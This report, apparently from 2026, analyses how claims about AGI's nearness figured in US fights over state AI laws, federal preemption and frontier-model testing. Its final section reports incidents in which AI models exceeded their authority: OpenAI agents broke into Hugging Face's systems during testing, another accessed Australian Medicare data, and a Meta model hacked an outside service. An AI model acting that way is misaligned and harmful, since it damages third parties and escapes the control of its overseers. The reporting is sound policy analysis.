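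A subcommittee debated AI regulation on May 21, 2025, the same week as the House vote. Its chairman, Gus Bilirakis, warned that "heavy-handed regulations" could ruin small start-ups and that America risked ceding its lead to China, "which is close on our heels" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America’s AI Opportunity*). The Republican majority asked in its briefing memo how much damage a patchwork of state laws was doing (R Street Institute, *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*). Hendrix (2025), introducing the hearing's transcript, wrote that Republicans dwelt on China and on the faults of the European Union's AI Act.

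One witness was Adam Thierer, a fellow at R Street, which had signed the letter against SB 1047. He told the subcommittee that European rules had "decimated" Europe's technology sector and that American legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months (Thierer, 2025).

Thierer's number makes the patchwork sound worse than it was, because legislatures reject or abandon most bills. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, were enacted. A company has to comply only with the laws that pass, though it may spend money fighting the other bills.

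The reasons that the moratorium's leading advocates gave therefore don't support Hanna and Bender's claim that promises of AGI "help motivate" it. A member may have raised AGI somewhere in the long hearing officially recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2025). But Bilirakis and the memo could have argued that AGI was coming and that states must not get in its way, and they cited start-ups, China and the patchwork of state laws instead.

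Better evidence for the claim comes from outside the hearing room. Hanna and Bender quote Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, who stood with President Trump at the January 2025 announcement of Stargate, a project to build AI infrastructure, and said that AGI was "coming very, very soon". The president therefore heard an investor say that AGI was near. But Son was promoting construction, and he made no request about state law in the quoted remarks.

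Two months later, OpenAI made a closer connection in its submission for the White House's AI Action Plan. It called for "the freedom to access and benefit from AGI", protected both from autocratic governments and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy", and described the world as "at the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity". OpenAI wanted to override state laws, and it made the kind of argument the critics describe by presenting laws as an obstacle to the benefits of AGI and suggesting that those benefits were near.

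But OpenAI's argument works just as well without AGI. In the summary on the company's website, the same sentence refers to "AI as it advances" instead. *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the company based its specific request for preemption on innovation and American leadership. The submission is good evidence that OpenAI paired AGI with a complaint about laws, but poor evidence that mentioning AGI influenced anyone in the House.

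Forecasts of AGI also make a ten-year moratorium harder to defend. Altman and Son had both predicted AGI by 2030, and a moratorium passed in 2025 would have run until 2035. A legislator who believed them would have been voting to stop states from enforcing their own rules until about five years after AGI was due. Someone who expected little to change in ten years had less to fear from the moratorium. A supporter of the moratorium who raised AGI would therefore have given wavering members a reason to vote no.

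Opponents of the moratorium didn't base their arguments on AGI either. In *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*, Schakowsky (2025) called it "a big handout to Big Tech" and said that state laws protect privacy and help stop scams. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

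The provision changed before the Senate voted on it. Republicans first limited certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure to states that held back on AI rules, PBS reported. They then offered to cut its term to five years and exempt some laws, including those protecting children. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated that compromise and abandoned it less than 24 hours later, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", she told the Senate on July 1. Her office's announcement, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), presents the vote as protection for Tennessee's creators and children.

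The 99 to 1 vote makes the idea look more unpopular than it was, since Republicans had been close to agreeing on a five-year version the day before. Even so, the vote is evidence against the view that AGI claims got the industry what it wanted in Congress. If such claims did influence the House, they didn't outweigh complaints about deepfakes, scams and children's safety in the Senate.

### Executive Order 14365 and the White House framework

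On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, reviving the link between state AI laws and broadband money that the Senate had just removed. On March 20, 2026, the White House proposed that Congress pass a "minimally burdensome national standard".

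The words "onerous" and "minimally burdensome" are about cost. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, praised the proposal for stressing "the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". "Urgency" could imply that he expected something decisive to happen soon, but the word is common in lobbying, and he didn't connect it to AGI.

Four months before the order, the administration's advisers Krishnan and, more cautiously, Sacks had played down the idea that AGI was imminent. This fits the suspicion that calling AGI distant also suits people who want fewer rules. But the administration's policy predated their remarks.

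Opponents of the order disputed its legality. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The group made the same objection in July 2026, after the Federal Trade Commission proposed to treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation.

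In Colorado, pressure weakened a state law before any court decided whether the federal government could override it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 act, which concerned AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. On May 14, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, a change that did not depend on claims about AGI. The privacy group said that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

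Complaints about differing state laws do not always succeed. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill, SB 5, even though the computer industry group had asked him to veto it and warned that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". State legislators have also organised against federal limits. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in a House draft, which they feared the technology industry would "weaponize" in court.

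### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required much less than SB 1047. According to Broadband Breakfast, large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and could foreseeably be accessed by children would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. The bill did not include SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

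The main known opponent was the White House, whose officials wrote on February 12, 2026 that they were "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill. They gave no reason in that sentence, but "unfixable" suggests that they objected to a state regulating frontier developers at all, because they could have proposed an amendment if they had only disliked a deadline or a threshold.

The letter came two months after the executive order against state AI laws and five weeks before the White House asked Congress for a national standard. That timing also fits a general opposition to state regulation, which would explain the letter whatever officials believed about AGI. Fiefia is the only person in this fight known to have used the speed of AI progress as an argument, which he did in opposing a three-year freeze on state laws.

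The bill died in the Senate, but opposing the White House doesn't seem to have hurt its author, Fiefia. In June he won a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote against Dan McCay, a sitting state senator. Primary voters choose for many reasons, so the result is at most a sign that Republicans in his district didn't mind the bill.

### Campaign money

A donation shows which side the donor is on but little about the donor's reasons. Leading the Future, which Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched, is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but not why the donors gave.

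Brockman helped launch the fund before he said that AGI had arrived, so that claim can't have been part of the original appeal. The prospect of AGI could still have influenced his thinking, since he had been working towards it for a decade.

His later statements don't fit easily with the simplest version of the critics' charge, because in his September interview he treated control of AI as the central question and safety as a requirement for OpenAI. He may believe that companies should ensure safety themselves, or that Congress should require it instead of the states. He could hold either belief and still pay for campaigns against state laws. But if AGI is here and control of it is the central question, voters can reasonably ask him which binding rules he would support, and they can't learn that from the fund's slogan about China.

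### How often nearness was the argument

The table sorts eleven statements against AI rules by the reasons the speakers gave in the passages discussed above. It omits the White House's letter on HB 286 because the quoted sentence contains no reason. "Cost" includes compliance costs, lost investment and the burden of differing state laws.

| Speaker and fight | Cost | China or US leadership | Harm is remote | AGI is near or here |
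|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz, SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NetChoice and seven groups, SB 1047 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lofgren, SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LeCun, SB 1047 | No | No | Yes | No |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, SB 1047 | Yes | No | Unclear ("premature") | No |
| Bilirakis, moratorium | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Republican hearing memo, moratorium | Yes | Yes | No | No |
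| Thierer, moratorium | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, submission on federal policy | Yes | Yes | No | In part |
| Schruers, White House framework | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Ten of the eleven speakers cited cost, and eight cited China or American leadership. Three said the harm was remote, all in the fight over SB 1047, the only one of these bills that was mainly about catastrophe. Only OpenAI's submission relied on AGI being near, and the company could have used another word for "AGI" without changing the argument.

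These are prominent opponents and the reasons they gave in public, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary lobbying or private meetings. Most executives' claims that AGI had arrived came after these fights, so an opponent of SB 1047 could have argued that AGI was near, but hardly that it had arrived.

Beliefs about AGI may also have mattered without appearing in anyone's stated reasons. A lead in AI is worth more if AGI is near, so a politician who says the country must beat China may be relying on a forecast he never states. Interviews with the officials who drafted the moratorium and the executive order could test this, but the documents can't, because Bilirakis would have had the same reason to talk about China if he saw AI as simply another important industry.

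These cases also cannot show whether AGI claims make opposition more successful, because opponents rarely made them, either in California and Utah, where they won, or in the Senate and Connecticut, where they lost.

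## Laws requested: when nearness is the reason given for regulating

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three companies trying to build AGI asked for regulation, partly because they thought very powerful AI was near. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* came out on June 10, an op-ed by Altman in the *Financial Times* on July 1, and Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on July 14. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the three had never before put such similar diagnoses and remedies in writing. Their requests are some evidence against the view that claims of nearness mainly help companies avoid rules. But companies can also ask for rules that serve their own interests, so the details of the proposals matter.

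### Three plans in five weeks

Hassabis wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". In January he had said five to ten years. He wants the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. At first, companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

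In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the watchdog running by the end of the year. He thought that within 18 months anyone might be able to download models with today's hacking abilities and much more dangerous biological and nuclear ones.

Amodei argues that legislatures move more slowly than AI. If models keep improving with added computing power for "only a year or two longer", he expects what he calls powerful AI, which would put it between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Congress can take several years to pass a law. He would treat frontier models like aircraft, which must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate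 the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, assess models and share the technology with countries and companies that follow the rules. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as one precedent. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out the difficulty that, while inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, outsiders can see very little of how a company trains a model.

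A month earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had described the American law the company wanted. OpenAI gave no date for AGI. It reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and thought this might become the main safety problem "of the coming decade". This forecast is much less specific than Amodei's.

None of the three relied on forecasts alone. Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had proved that AI now matters to national security. He said the risks had been too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for anyone to write good rules, so Anthropic later supported laws that only required disclosure. His later support for compulsory tests counts against the suspicion that he cited immature science in 2024 only to delay regulation.

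Companies also had a practical reason to want a settled procedure. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A company that expects officials to intervene anyway may well prefer a test with a time limit. This could explain part of Hassabis's timing, but not Amodei's, because the Commerce Department's order seems to have come a few days after his essay.

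Amodei also argues for lighter regulation of other industries because he thinks powerful AI is near. He expects AI to produce far more drug candidates than the approval system can handle, and wants regulators to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments and to approve very effective treatments faster. This argument is closer to what AI Now describes than anything he writes about AI developers, though he explains how AI would produce the benefit.

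He also accepts the premise of the race narrative. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines, and concludes that democracies should deny advanced chips to their adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. A person can therefore believe the race is decisive and still want binding tests at home.

### What the companies would have to do

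The companies' plans differ most on who could stop a release and what would happen to state laws.

| | Hassabis | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How near | AGI in "a few short years" | No date | Powerful AI likely if current trends hold for a year or two |
| Testing before release | Voluntary, later compulsory | Compulsory once the federal testers are ready | Compulsory |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, once testing is compulsory | No | Yes, in a form left open |
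| State laws on the same risks | Not mentioned | Override them | Keep them unless federal law is as strong |

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay would bind Anthropic itself. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. These developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and give an independent evaluator their unredacted risk reports. The evaluator would publish a review that includes any disagreement with the developer. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue.

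Anthropic is more cautious about blocking models, however, than Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests. The company lists options, and in the one it describes most fully, an agency acts after a violation, for example when an evaluator finds that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to satisfy the regulator before its planes carry passengers. Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to sue rather than impose penalties itself. Both limits on the agency would guard against the political favouritism that Amodei worries about.

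OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, to evaluate the most capable ones before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't stop a release. The requirement would begin only when CAISI had enough staff and expertise, and a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. If companies submitted ten models and CAISI could evaluate only four in time, the other six could be released without a completed federal evaluation. OpenAI also asks Congress to fund CAISI properly, which would make this less likely.

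In June, Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that Altman was in Washington to argue against requiring approvals for AI models. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought the plan reasonable because testing by a civilian agency would not turn into a licensing regime. But Altman wrote that commercial pressures can lead to "unsafe racing", and without licensing, a company under those pressures would still decide whether to release its model, although licensing does give officials power they could abuse.

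OpenAI wants federal law to start from the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A company may give up little by supporting these laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that states enacted modest bills that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. But OpenAI says the three laws should be a federal law's foundation and "not its endpoint", and its plan for federal evaluations goes beyond them.

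OpenAI's conduct while states were debating these laws is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine California's bill. He also alleged that the company used its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics, including Encode, so he is not a neutral witness. Leading the Future, the political fund that Brockman helped launch, opposed the congressional candidacy of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law. Two months later OpenAI presented both laws as models for Congress. Praising a law after it passes is weaker evidence of wanting it than supporting the bill beforehand, as Amodei says Anthropic did in all three states.

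### Preemption and the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI asks Congress to override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a federal framework exists. Under what it calls "reverse federalism", states work out common rules and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. Lehane (2026) set out the company's position in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He encouraged states to pass matching laws until Congress acts, but warned them against "policy creep" and doing highly technical reviews of their own.

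Anthropic would let states legislate freely unless Congress enacts rules at least as strong as the strongest in the company's framework. Even then, federal law would displace state law only on specific subjects, such as testing the largest models for catastrophic risks. Axios reported that all three company leaders wanted national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. That summary obscures a disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hassabis's essay doesn't mention state law.

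Congress was already considering a draft, released by Obernolte and Trahan on June 4, that would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model for three years. DLA Piper (2026) explains that "development" covered everything a developer does before deployment, so the draft reached well beyond frontier safety. According to a document from Trahan's office, reported by Roll Call, it would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. In return, developers with over $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

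Reactions differed within industry as well as between industry and its critics. Lehane called the two representatives' proposal "a productive step forward". Less than a week after the draft appeared, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

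The FRONTIER Act, which the same representatives introduced in July, limited preemption to transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan moved to floor preemption, which would let Illinois, for example, keep a stricter audit rule than the federal one. That is incompatible with the single national framework OpenAI wants. Her reasons may have had nothing to do with AGI. Carson's group had been running advertisements against preemption in her home state of Massachusetts since June, and her party won both chambers of Congress the same month she changed her position.

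A three-year freeze fits badly with the companies' forecasts. If it began in early 2027, it would last until early 2030, covering the whole period in which Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive. Someone who believed him would want either strong federal rules in force from the start or states to keep their powers. Anthropic's position is consistent with that. OpenAI's is harder to reconcile, because states would lose their powers once the federal framework was in place, but federal evaluation would wait until CAISI was ready.

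Keith reported that at a panel on December 1, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep state authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia, Butler and the industry all accept some national standard for frontier models but disagree about what should happen if it turns out to be weak.

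### Whether the rules would favour the largest companies

Axios reported the fear that certification would entrench OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to get through it. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.04% for one earning $50 billion.

Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities, and would let any organisation qualify as a frontier laboratory by building a good enough model. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small companies even if they trained very large models. These exemptions address most of the complaint about cost, but they do less for a company that is about to catch up, which would take on the full burden just as it became a serious competitor.

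The companies' influence over the tests is a bigger concern. Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would provide most of the money, and the body would at first consult the companies when developing its tests. He told Axios that independent experts would hold most of the board seats, and he expects the body to write its own secret tests eventually. He also presented being tested as an attraction, calling it "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", which implies that certification would have commercial value.

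A body like FINRA would also need a supervisor. Fortune (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Congress would have to give another agency that power or leave AI safety under a financial regulator. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, news that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal came three days after Hassabis's essay. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting a similar offer that company leaders had made at the G7 summit, provided that governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable.

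Leaving things as they were could also favour incumbents. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that in August smaller companies objected to the government's unpublished testing rules while the largest companies were meeting officials to discuss them. A company that can't read the rules is worse off than one that must pay to comply with them, so a published law with a revenue threshold might help smaller firms.

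Developers who let anyone download their models have a separate complaint, because Hassabis would apply the rules to open and closed models alike. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued in July that open models help American developers and people defending computer systems, and persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Nvidia gains when more organisations build and run models on its chips. The argument for testing open models is still strong, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

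### Requests for a way to slow down

On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day it had 1,224, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

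The signers based their request on nearness, writing that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they didn't ask for a pause, and Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The letter therefore requested the ability to slow down later and didn't oblige any company to do anything.

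Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the reason companies give for not slowing down alone as a prisoner's dilemma. If its rivals slow down, a company gains a lead by continuing, and if they continue, it falls behind by stopping. Each company therefore continues, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. An enforceable agreement changes the choice only if each company can check that the others are complying. This is a good argument for a government role, but it is also convenient for companies, because they can use it to justify continuing until an agreement exists.

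On July 27, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported Altman's view that the singularity, the point at which AI progress outruns human ability to predict it, had begun. An expert in the article disputed that a recent security breach involving OpenAI's agents proved this. On July 29, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. The critics' simplest theory doesn't predict that he would talk about restraint while claiming that the singularity had begun.

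In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier AI laws told the AI companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. They wrote that coordinated initiatives were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. The legislators were asking companies to act voluntarily, while the companies' employees were asking the government to act. The legislators may have turned to the companies because a state can't control the pace of research in other states or countries.

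Five days later OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI reported that Altman promised to match this commitment and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither commitment slows AI development, though an evaluator inside a company could tell the public when that company should slow down.

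Other replies were less welcoming. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected guardrails and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Axios. Several of the most powerful people in the industry had now said the technology was close to escaping control, but this did not persuade him to ask for a law.

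### Lawmakers who cite nearness

In September Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Landes identifies the bills as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. According to his summary, the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

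Anthropic's framework sets its threshold at the same number of operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Under the framework, a developer above that threshold that also met the revenue or spending condition would have to test its models and publish the results. Under the Sanders and Casar bills, it would have to stop until a federal review process was running. The companies' requests are therefore milder than what some lawmakers want, and a company that feared the stricter bills would have a reason to promote a milder one. This is less likely to have been their original motive, because the companies published their plans two to three months before the bills appeared.

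The permanent ban needs a definition of superintelligence, and a threshold based on the number of computing operations does not provide one. Landes writes that it would have to survive constitutional scrutiny. Microsoft and OpenAI once planned to have an expert panel decide what counted as AGI, with money at stake. Under the ban, a court might have to decide what counts as superintelligence before sending someone to prison.

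After the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked for a pause, regulation of the frontier companies and a ban on superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" to act, and Ansari wrote that "it can't wait until 2027". Responding to Wang's post, she asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn Congress. This is the clearest case of a member of Congress citing warnings from inside the industry as a reason to legislate.

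The bills were already two months old when Wang posted, so the post did not produce them. Sanders had other reasons as well. In the same statement he attacked "the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs" and called for a national moratorium on data centres. In November, voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures restricting data centres. Landes warns against treating those votes as support for a ban on superintelligence, because the campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

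Opponents of an American pause say it would let China take the lead. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, wants an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a deal with China to make the halt international. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, argues that China is also concerned about existential risk. If they are wrong about China's willingness, the United States would hold back its own AI development without gaining much safety.

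Both bills were still in committee when Landes wrote. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto bills and the Senate's procedures give the minority ways to block them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

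Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for more than this. The reported terms don't include the fines or published reviews that Anthropic proposed in June, or OpenAI's proposed requirement that companies submit models to CAISI. A company that signs a weak agreement may still want a strong law, since it can't pass one itself. Whether the signers keep pressing Congress for those duties, and pay for the campaign as Anthropic has promised to, will be better evidence of what they want than their signatures.

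The accord fits Yew and Judge's prediction that voluntary commitments will stand in for duties, although it could not override state statutes and did not stop Congress. Trahan's change of position and Ansari's demands both came afterwards. Trump's June executive order also set up only voluntary reviews of new models. The government did use compulsion against Anthropic that month, through export controls.

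The three speakers at the December panel doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Matt Schruers of the computer industry's trade group expected some federal movement, while Butler did not expect the president to sign a bill in that time. If they are right, there will be no such law by December 2027, about halfway through the period in which Amodei expects powerful AI.

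## Whether AGI claims move responsibility away from companies

The White House accord places no legal duty on AI companies, so responsibility for harm still depends on older law and on whom officials and the public choose to blame. Critics argue that AGI claims influence both. If a company describes its system as close to a person, with its own goals and judgment, any harm looks like the system's act and the company seems more like a bystander than the maker of a faulty product.

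Claims that an AI system is AGI could lead people to hold the system responsible for harm, as they would a driver who runs a red light, instead of looking to its maker, as they would if a car's brakes failed. But comparing AI to a person can also hurt the company, because an employer usually has to pay for damage that its employees do at work. Testing whether AGI claims move responsibility away from companies therefore requires looking separately at how companies describe incidents, whom people blame, and what courts and regulators accept as an excuse.

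### Three incidents in the companies' words

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "a combination of OpenAI models" had driven the incident and described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It mentioned people mainly when describing what went well, as when its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI admitted, in the passive voice, that certain safeguards had been left off on purpose, but did not say who had decided this. It also expected such incidents to "become more commonplace", which could lead readers to see the event as part of a wider trend instead of a lapse at one company.

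OpenAI gave a much fuller account on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The account still attributes nearly every harmful act to models and agents, and it cites the incident as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But the company used "we" when describing its serious failure to extend the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests. It also disclosed that one of its teams had noticed forbidden behaviour in late May, although the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not understand what it meant.

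OpenAI's own figures make it hard to attribute the incident to the models' autonomy. When its researchers later measured how readily a model would attack infrastructure during the same kind of test, the tendency fell more than 100-fold once they added the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the attack, but people chose the conditions that made it much more likely. The company's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and an alert in June did not stop the testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's decision to publish these findings suggests that it was not trying to shift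 the blame to its models.

For the outside review, OpenAI asked METR and a second independent group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes what the agents did, but not how people at OpenAI handled the warnings of May and June. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office listed questions OpenAI had not answered, including how it had classified the models' risk before the test and how often its internal models had exceeded their authority in the past year. Both questions concern decisions and records that only the company's staff could explain.

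OpenAI came closest to what the critics describe when discussing another case, which it called the "wiki incident". It spoke publicly about the case only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company then said that its disclosure practices needed to expand "for this new phase of model capabilities", and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour. The first remark presents progress in AI as the reason for a failure to tell people. The second is probably true, but a company doesn't need an industry standard to warn anyone its software has affected.

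On June 18, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10 by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The email came 84 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after the company found out.

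Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes his opening statement from the *Guardian*: "our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not directed to". He then said, "We also should have handled our response better." Kwon made the models the subject when describing the intrusion and the company the subject when describing its delayed response. That division is fair, since the models did not decide when to send the email.

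Kwon also called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". But Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, a Portuguese news report, says the company treated the incident as a new type of threat from AI systems that can act autonomously. The descriptions are compatible, but calling the threat new implies that the company could hardly have prepared for it, while calling the breach unsophisticated gives the public less reason to be alarmed.

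Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future and review its agents' activity back to November 2025. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The Australian government set up a task force to investigate. Emails and texts covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra as well as at OpenAI.

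On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company's online service during a security test, Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. A spokesperson first attributed the model's internet access to a "misconfiguration by Irregular", the testing company Meta had hired, and then said the model had exploited a flaw in the outside service. Neither statement mentioned a mistake by Meta. The company did not name the model or the victim, and it promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts". Irregular answered that this was the problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before and that it involved no "sophisticated cyber action".

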